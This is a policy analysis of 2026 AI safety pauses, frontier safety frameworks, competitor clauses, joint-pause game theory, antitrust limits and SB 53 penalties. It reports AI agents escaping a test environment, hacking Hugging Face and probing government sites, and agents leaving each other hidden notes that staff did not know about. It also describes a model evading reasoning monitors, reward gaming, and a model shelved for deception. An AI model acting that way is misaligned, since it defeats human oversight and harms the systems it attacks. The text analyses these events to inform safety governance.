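OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, around the time it concluded that a new model might have reached the highest danger level in its safety framework. This is the best-known case in which a framework may have slowed a company down. But OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems, which was a good reason to pause even without a framework. A less dramatic case from 2025 caused no visible delay, but it is better evidence that a framework can change what a company does.

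### Anthropic's stronger safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic's policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels and called for the third, ASL-3, once a model could substantially help someone with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below this threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

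Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards switched on. It had not established that the model was over the capability threshold that requires them, but it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards include filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights.

The safeguards were ready when the model was, so outsiders could not see any delay. The burden fell earlier, on Anthropic's teams, and Karnofsky doubts they would have done the work as well without a written goal. Nobody outside the company can check his claim. But the work did not follow a public accident, so fear of repeating one cannot explain it.

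Many of Anthropic's staff already worried about biological weapons, so they might have built the filters even without a policy. OpenAI strengthened its biological safeguards in June 2025, as its models were approaching a threshold in its framework, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The thresholds may have prompted both companies to act, or both may have noticed the same danger at the same time.

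The policy also had less effect where following it was inconvenient. Anthropic dropped its rule on insiders that same month and left the filters off for contractors.

### OpenAI's Astra model

If a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

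Events then moved quickly in 2026:

- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It had already stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, and it reviewed them one by one before restarting them.
- **7 August:** OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the breach, was Critical. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls.
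- **18 August:** OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.
- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted that run.
- **1 September:** OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.
- **3 September:** OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading AI company to slow down because of what its own model could do.

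### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs and tests on Astra in August instead of halting all work, which fits the framework only on a generous reading. The rule may not have applied yet, because OpenAI had not formally rated the model as Critical. But the framework also calls for extra safeguards during development if OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach that level.

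Alternatively, the controls OpenAI announced on 7 August may have counted as the Critical standard. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" such a standard, and a company can write a standard much faster than it can meet one. A separate rule requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether they do.

OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

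OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), these included:

- stronger isolation for any run that executes code written by a model
- network controls designed so that one compromised program cannot reach the internet by itself
- automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning, and of tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol
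- more evidence that models behave as intended before the largest run goes ahead.

If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This condition is specific enough for an auditor to check. The condition about good behaviour is much vaguer because OpenAI set no figure for how much evidence would be enough. When the large run restarted, outsiders had to take the company's word that it was safe to continue.

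### What did the pause cost, and what did it change?

OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face breach at $4 million to $15 million, but that expense is separate from the pause.

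The release was probably not delayed for long. OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. The company had not given a release date beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell how much sooner it would otherwise have launched the model.

The Critical rating had a clearer effect on who could use Astra and for what. A limited group of organisations got Astra first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI blocked advanced uses such as writing code to exploit security flaws. A small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders that access later.

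OpenAI also published test results to justify the release. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests in a set designed to get round its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI admitted a weakness in one of its safeguards, the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in that reasoning, and when researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient, partly because Astra broke fewer rules than Sol when nobody had asked it to hide anything. That decision may have been reasonable, but OpenAI had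 a financial interest in selling the model.

### Was the framework the reason for the pause?

The dates suggest that the breach prompted the two-week pause. On 18 August, OpenAI described the pause as already over. If it lasted a full 14 days, it began by 4 August, two days before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. *Path to Astra* also places the pause "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" and says it was meant to make the training systems more secure.

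This timing is not conclusive. OpenAI may have rounded up a shorter pause, or it may have acted early because it expected Astra to reach the threshold. Forlini reported that the company also said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made them more urgent. A company has an obvious reason to prefer that account, though, since a planned precaution looks better than a response to an accident.

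The framework probably had more influence on what happened after 7 August. OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra because of the possible Critical rating, and much of the work on the model stayed on hold until it met those controls. The government does not seem to have ordered the delay. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

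Anthropic is the most useful comparison because in February it had withdrawn its promise to pause. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

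Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the pause to incidents in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic had also slowed some work before those incidents became public. In February, it discarded three days of training after finding that a model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. That spring, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work and stopped developing most new product features.

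A company can therefore slow parts of its work even when no promise requires it to. But Anthropic paused only its riskier training, may have been following OpenAI's example, and still had a safety policy.

Other pressures affected both companies. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry thought the pauses were a direct result of the letter. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which could have influenced them either way, since investors might worry about uncontrolled models or about falling behind. Lawsuits and letters from state attorneys general may have added to the pressure, though only those that OpenAI received or expected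 before its pause could have helped cause it.

OpenAI also had a strong interest in fixing its security. Its agents had been leaving each other notes for months on a message board that staff did not know about. A company in that position would want to regain control of its systems whether or not it had published a framework. The framework lists OpenAI's own infrastructure among the possible targets of a Critical model.

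The rule for the smallest effective penalty helps explain why these causes are so hard to separate. Suppose OpenAI lost 100 by pausing, and its other reasons for pausing were worth 95. The prospect of losing slightly more than 5 by breaking its framework would then have been enough to make it pause. If its other reasons were worth 110, it would have paused anyway, and outsiders would have seen the same pause.

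Some critics wanted a more dependable arrangement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". John Strand, who owns a security company, complained that AI companies had warned everyone else about the need for safeguards more than a year earlier but had not adopted them. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes him calling for outside oversight.

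### The model OpenAI decided not to release

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Within hours, it paused training of its latest models again, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

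Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, she said it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Ray reported that OpenAI would not release the model, while Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay.

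This sacrifice differed from the August pause because OpenAI gave up a product it was about to sell. The loss is hard to estimate because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra.

The framework supported the decision but probably did not require it. It sets no fixed limit on how deceptive a model may be. If a model has High or Critical abilities, OpenAI must account for any tendency to deceive that testers have found when it argues that its safeguards are good enough. GPT-6 Astra had Critical abilities, so its successor probably fell under this rule.

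But OpenAI could satisfy the rule by arguing that the model showed few signs of deception, that monitoring would catch harmful actions, or that the model lacked the access it would need to do serious damage. The first argument would have been difficult to make for GPT-6.1 Astra, but the framework still allowed OpenAI's leaders to release a deceptive model under tight restrictions if they thought the restrictions were sufficient. Jain's published remarks referred to a "bar" for safety and alignment, not to a threshold in the framework.

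The decision also came at a politically convenient time. OpenAI confirmed it the day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House. This was while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for the industry to slow down. But The Wall Street Journal reported the decision first, so OpenAI may not have planned it as publicity. The researchers who tested the model had raised concerns, which may be enough to explain the decision.

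### What evidence would settle the question?

OpenAI's internal records would be the most direct evidence. Under the framework, the company documents the reports made to its Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning. Dated copies would show when the two-week pause began and whether anybody had cited the Critical rule by then. They might also show that some managers wanted to continue but gave way because of the rule. A training schedule from June, before the breach, would help show what the company would otherwise have done. An independent auditor could examine these records without publishing them.

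Researchers could also compare companies with similar models but different frameworks. For example, if xAI, which has a vaguer framework, had a model as good at hacking as Astra and kept training it after a similar breach, it would seem more likely that OpenAI's framework led to its pause. But there are only a few such companies, and they also differ in their finances, leaders and accidents.

A third approach is to compare decisions within one company. OpenAI's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If the thresholds matter, OpenAI should slow down more readily when a model crosses one than when it finds an equally serious problem outside them. In September 2026, the company stopped training and held back a model because of bad behaviour, but did not announce that a model had crossed a new threshold. Incidents and staff concerns therefore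 seem able to slow OpenAI on their own.

The ideal test would come from a model crossing a threshold when there has been no recent breach, no White House meeting is due, and a rival is about to release something better. If OpenAI delayed the release under those conditions, its framework would be a much more likely explanation.

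## Can a company keep its pledge when rivals have made none?

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead without making AI any safer, and its executives can foresee this when they write the pledge. A smoker who puts down a deposit to help her quit wants to quit both before and after a craving, so the deposit only has to get her through the craving itself. The executives, however, may conclude even after calm thought that pausing alone is worse than not pausing, and in that case there is no earlier, wiser plan for a penalty to protect.

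A pledge could still be useful if it changed what rivals did, the way Schelling's house buyer used a bet to influence the seller. Whether a small stake can do that depends on who else has one.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause or race. The table shows how well a company does overall, counting both profit and safety.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
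|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 5 | 2 |

Each company does better by racing, whether the other pauses (5 instead of 4) or races (2 instead of 0). So both race and get 2, though each would get 4 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies.

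Now suppose one company has made a pledge and would lose 1.5 by racing. Its rival has made none and still races. The company would get 0 by pausing and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by racing, so it races too. The pledge lowers its payoff by 1.5 without changing either company's behaviour. A penalty above 2 would make it pause, but it would then get 0 while its rival got 5.

If both companies would forfeit a stake of 1.5 by racing, a joint pause becomes stable, because a company that expects its rival to pause gets 4 by pausing and only 3.5 by racing. A stake that would only hurt a company pledging alone can therefore be enough to keep both companies pausing when both pledge.

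But racing together also remains stable, because 0.5 is still more than 0. With any shared penalty between 1 and 2, the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. If the penalty is 1.5, a company should pause when it thinks its rival is more likely than not to pause. If the penalty is 1.1, it would have to be more than 90% sure that its rival will pause.

The most doubtful number in the table is the 0 for pausing alone. Williams and Freund argue that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible sign of danger and could have pushed others to act. If executives valued that possibility at more than 2, they would pause alone even without a penalty. Anthropic is more pessimistic in *When AI builds itself*, where it argues that a lone pause would change which company was in front but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing.

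### Do people cooperate when others do?

Many people will cooperate if others do, but usually not quite as much. For *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked 44 students in Zurich how much they would pay into a shared fund for each amount the rest of their group might pay. Paying nothing was always the most profitable choice, and roughly 30% of the students offered nothing whatever the others paid. About half offered more when the others paid more, but most of them offered slightly less than the others paid, so cooperation would probably shrink over time.

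Those students faced no penalty. An older experiment is closer to the game with a shared penalty, because no player could gain by undercutting the group. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had players choose numbers from 1 to 7. Everyone earned the most if the whole group chose 7, but a player who chose 7 earned little if anyone else chose a low number. In groups of 14 to 16, most players were choosing 1 by the tenth round. When the same two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs settled on 7.

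Only a few companies build frontier models, so the result for pairs is mildly encouraging. But the players saw after every round how the group had done and could try again, whereas a company might discover too late that its rival had never paused.

### What do the competitor clauses allow?

A competitor clause lets a company loosen its safeguards if a rival proceeds without equivalent ones. The main clauses differ in what triggers them and what the company must do next. The terms on competitors in Anthropic's current policy create duties instead of exceptions.

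| Clause | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless developer is about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival has passed a capability threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements if it says so publicly, adds little to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival |
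| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic clearly leads with a model that can automate AI research | Anthropic must delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for safety | Anthropic must match their protection, and delay if necessary |

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to adopt any better safeguard a rival has introduced, if it can do so at a similar cost. It does not promise to delay a model in order to adopt one.

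Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless, but under the new policy it begins with weaker ones and must strengthen them if rivals are careful or far behind. This reversal matters most when nobody knows how careful the rivals are, because a company in doubt still had its duty under the 2024 clause but is free to continue under the current terms. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

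The terms also leave out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the terms do not cover, but does not promise to.

### Are these clauses honest or empty?

The best argument for a competitor clause is that outsiders can predict from it what the company will do. If executives would never pause alone, an unconditional promise misleads everyone who relies on it. A conditional promise is also easier for a rival to believe, because keeping it is less likely to ruin the company.

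The objection is that some rival will nearly always be careless. If every company with a clause like OpenAI's may lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, then a developer with no framework sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's other conditions limit how far it can lower its safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

Judging by the game, a condition could strengthen a pledge instead of making it empty. Suppose a company will copy whatever its rival does, and the rival knows this. The rival would get 4 by pausing and 2 by racing, so it would pause. This works only if the rival is willing to go first and trusts the company to follow, and the company can see what the rival did.

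AI companies do not yet meet these conditions. They can see each other's products but very little of each other's training. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals requires strong evidence about all of them, so one secretive company could release Anthropic from the promise. Companies probably wrote these clauses in good faith, but until they can check on one another, the clauses mostly serve as excuses.

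### The conditional pledges of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic went further than its own policy. It wrote in *When AI builds itself* that if companies could verify each other's conduct, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers near the frontier did the same. This is a loose conditional pledge. A conditional pledge binds only if named others make and keep the same promise, but Anthropic did not name the other developers and said only that it expected to comply. It also wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but did not specify any of these itself.

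That summer's employee letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), eventually had 1,386 signatures. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. According to Axios, Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three measures:

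- **Embedded evaluators:** each company gives outside experts the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its safety commitments.
- **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of its main rivals backed the essay within hours. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed "working through".

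None of these replies specified how much companies should slow down, when they should start or what would happen to one that cheated. Altman did promise that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to evaluators. Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction without saying what Google would do. Even Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, not to halt, and he thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

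That limit also matters in the game. If a developer outside the agreement reduced the value of a joint pause from 4 to 3, a shared penalty of 1.5 would no longer be enough to deter racing, which would yield 3.5 after the penalty.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that refusing would show their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour them. A company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown could still refuse, though the dare was a reasonable test of sincerity. In the game, both companies would welcome a joint pause, but neither would pause alone.

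However, a company can sometimes act before its rivals do. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public that year, saying the company had too much safety work to do. Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, although no rival had agreed to hold anything back.

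### A standards body run by the industry

An industry body could impose the same duties and penalties on all its members. Hassabis proposed one in July, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). It would test frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers.

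The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies were discussing an AI standards body by mid-September, and that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. They planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

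Unlike FINRA, the new body would have no government oversight. American law requires most stockbrokers to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels has to leave the business. An AI company that disliked a ruling could leave the new body and keep operating. Responsible Care had the same weakness, since the chemical association could expel a company but could not stop it from making chemicals.

The body may also struggle to recruit every company that matters. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If Meta stayed out, the members would again face a rival with no pledge. Meta did sign the Joint Commitment two weeks later, but that accord has no set penalty and no limit on the pace of development.

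### Could companies check on each other?

A joint pause needs reliable checks because the gain from cheating is largest when everybody else has stopped. Suppose a company gets 4 from an honest pause and 5 from racing in secret if nobody notices. If its rival catches it and resumes work, so that both are racing, the cheat gets 2. With no other penalty, cheating is worse on average than pausing if the chance of detection is more than one in three. But if detection comes late enough for the cheat to keep some of its head start and get 3.5, that chance must be more than two in three, so early detection matters as much as reliable detection.

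Anthropic thinks even detection would be harder for AI than for most weapons, because companies can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and the chips and data have many innocent uses. Countries have verified arms treaties, but the necessary trust and equipment took decades to build.

Embedded evaluators could help among companies that accept them. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's version would give evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Rivals could rely on these reports without seeing each other's secrets. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the policy researcher Miranda Bogen warns that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves; somebody also has to make the company fix what they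 find.

Checks between countries would be much harder. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that governments would refuse to let others inspect their most advanced systems, and that nobody could force a powerful country to comply even if it were caught cheating. A pause would not necessarily need force, because the other countries could respond to a violation by resuming their own work. That threat would deter a country only if it expected to gain little before the others noticed.

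Amodei seems to accept much of this. He thinks the most achievable global agreement is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expects a speed limit on AI that improves itself to be much harder to negotiate.

### Would a joint pause be legal?

American antitrust law may forbid the kind of agreement that would make a pause work. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms. But they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that notifications, checks and penalties for cheating would make a pause more effective, but would also help prove that the companies had an agreement.

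He illustrates this with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which one company's failed safety test would lead others to pause work on similar models. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, the legal risk would be low, but the pause would be unlikely to hold. If each signed a separate contract with a shared auditor, the risk would be higher, but the scheme would be easier to defend. A formal agreement between the companies would carry the most risk.

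Safety may not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. A society of engineers once told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic if the risk were catastrophic. But a company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused, so lawyers may advise against taking the chance.

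In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. A conditional pledge has to be public for rivals to respond to it, but a public offer followed by public acceptances can look like a deal, whatever the court decides in this case.

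The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, and the administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That suspicion could be right. In the game, each company prefers a joint pause to a race, but its reason might be that the pause is safer or that it can charge more when rivals release nothing new. Outsiders could not tell which from the company's enthusiasm for a pause.

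Some lawyers think the companies have more freedom than they claim. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing legal routes allow joint safety work. This is most plausible for work that doesn't hold back anyone's product, such as sharing test methods. In Europe, companies can't get individual exemptions from antitrust law, because the European Union abolished them in 2004.

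Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that makes every frontier developer stop at specified capability thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Such a law could also impose the same penalty on every company it covered, as the game requires, but an American law would not bind developers in China.

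## Do legal fines make safety frameworks binding?

California has made it illegal for a large AI company to break its own safety framework, but the maximum fine for each violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. A company may publish a report on time to avoid a fine that small, but it probably wouldn't hold back a model. Investigations and lawsuits could cost a company much more.

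### What does California's law require?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The duty to comply turns a soft commitment into a hard one, because a breach can now cost the company money.

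The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it sets capability thresholds, which safeguards follow from its test results, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how good the safeguards must be. It also does not require any company to promise a pause, but a company that writes that promise into its framework has a legal duty to keep it.

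Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, and they have 30 days after a significant change to publish the new version and their reasons. A company can therefore loosen a rule shortly before the rule would apply, and the public may not find out for a month. But a later change does not excuse a breach of the version in force at the time.

Other duties leave developers less choice. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model. Publishing a report as late as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro would now probably break the law, unless the model was exempt because it was shared mainly for development or evaluation.

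### How large is the fine?

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing. Spread over the quarter's 92 days, that is about $185 million a day, or $128,000 a minute:

$1,000,000 ÷ $128,000 ≈ 7.8 minutes

The average smoker in the Philippine experiment had about 20% of a month's income at stake. The same share of Anthropic's monthly revenue would be more than $1.1 billion. A $1 million fine is about 17 hours' revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, so the fine is a larger share of revenue for the smallest companies the law covers.

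Suppose holding back a model for one day cost Anthropic just 1% of that day's revenue, or about $1.8 million. The maximum fine of $1 million would change its decision only if its other reasons for waiting were already worth more than $800,000. Duties such as publishing a document or reporting an incident are much cheaper, so the fine is more likely to make companies comply with those. But it could also lead companies to see a breach as something they can pay for, as parents seem to have done when Haifa day-care centres fined them for lateness.

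The total fine could be larger if one decision counts as several violations, and SB 53 does not say how to count them. Even so, the state would have to prove about 185 violations, each fined at the maximum, for the total to equal one day of Anthropic's revenue.

California's legislators had considered much larger penalties. They cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million during drafting, according to a California Assembly analysis. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied the penalty to the cost of the computing used to train a model. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a company could have owed up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If the computing cost $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

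### How do other laws compare?

New York has adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, while the European Union can impose much larger fines under its AI Act.

| | Main duty | Maximum fine | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
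| European Union | Assess and reduce the serious risks of the most powerful general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American policy institute AEI, found that all three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

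New York's larger fine would equal about 23 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The European maximum equals about 11 days' revenue, but it is calculated from the previous financial year's revenue, so it is a smaller burden for a company that is growing quickly. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier.

The EU's AI Act also differs from the American laws in requiring companies to reduce certain risks, whatever they have promised. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes writing a safety framework with specified contents. A company that makes weak promises and keeps them may comply with California's law but can still break the European one.

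The state laws may not last in their current form. Congress could override SB 53 with a stricter or weaker federal law.

### What else could a breach cost?

A company accused of breaking its framework has to pay lawyers, and its executives may spend months answering questions. It may also have to hand over records it would rather keep private. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish but requires them to keep the full information for five years, so investigators may be able to obtain it later.

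Investors could impose a much larger penalty. If a company is worth $500 billion, a 1% fall in its share price costs its shareholders $5 billion, 5,000 times the maximum fine. But Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in share prices after companies missed their climate targets. Investors may care more about a court case that could restrict a company's products, though they may also treat a small fine as good news if they had feared something worse.

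Because SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, the state can still use older laws against misleading or unfair business practices, and penalties under those laws may add up to more than $1 million. Those laws applied to AI companies before SB 53, so even a voluntary promise carried some legal risk if a company misled the public about keeping it.

### The first accusations against OpenAI

OpenAI faced an accusation under SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "High" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, so it treated the model as High.

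The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required further safeguards at this level against the model itself behaving deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

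OpenAI may have been describing its original intention accurately. But it wrote the ambiguous rule, applied it to its own model and chose the less demanding reading. OpenAI published that version of the framework in April 2025, before SB 53 passed, so the law cannot have caused the ambiguity. The law did make the ambiguity more useful, because an unclear rule can now help a company avoid a fine as well as criticism.

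A court could reject OpenAI's reading. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, however, so the Midas Project could publish its complaint but had to rely on the state to act on it.

In September, the group made a second accusation, about the Astra models. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group claimed that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on "loss of control", and had not done so. This should be easier to settle than the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex because anyone can look for a missing document, although OpenAI might argue that something it had already published met the commitment.

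### California's lawsuit

California's first major case against OpenAI arose from the company's security failures, not its disputed framework wording. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. He then announced a legal demand for information from OpenAI (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November.

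*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. Other kinds of incident also count, including deception by a model that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. But a company can lose control of its agents for days without having to tell the state.

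California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its cover page: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

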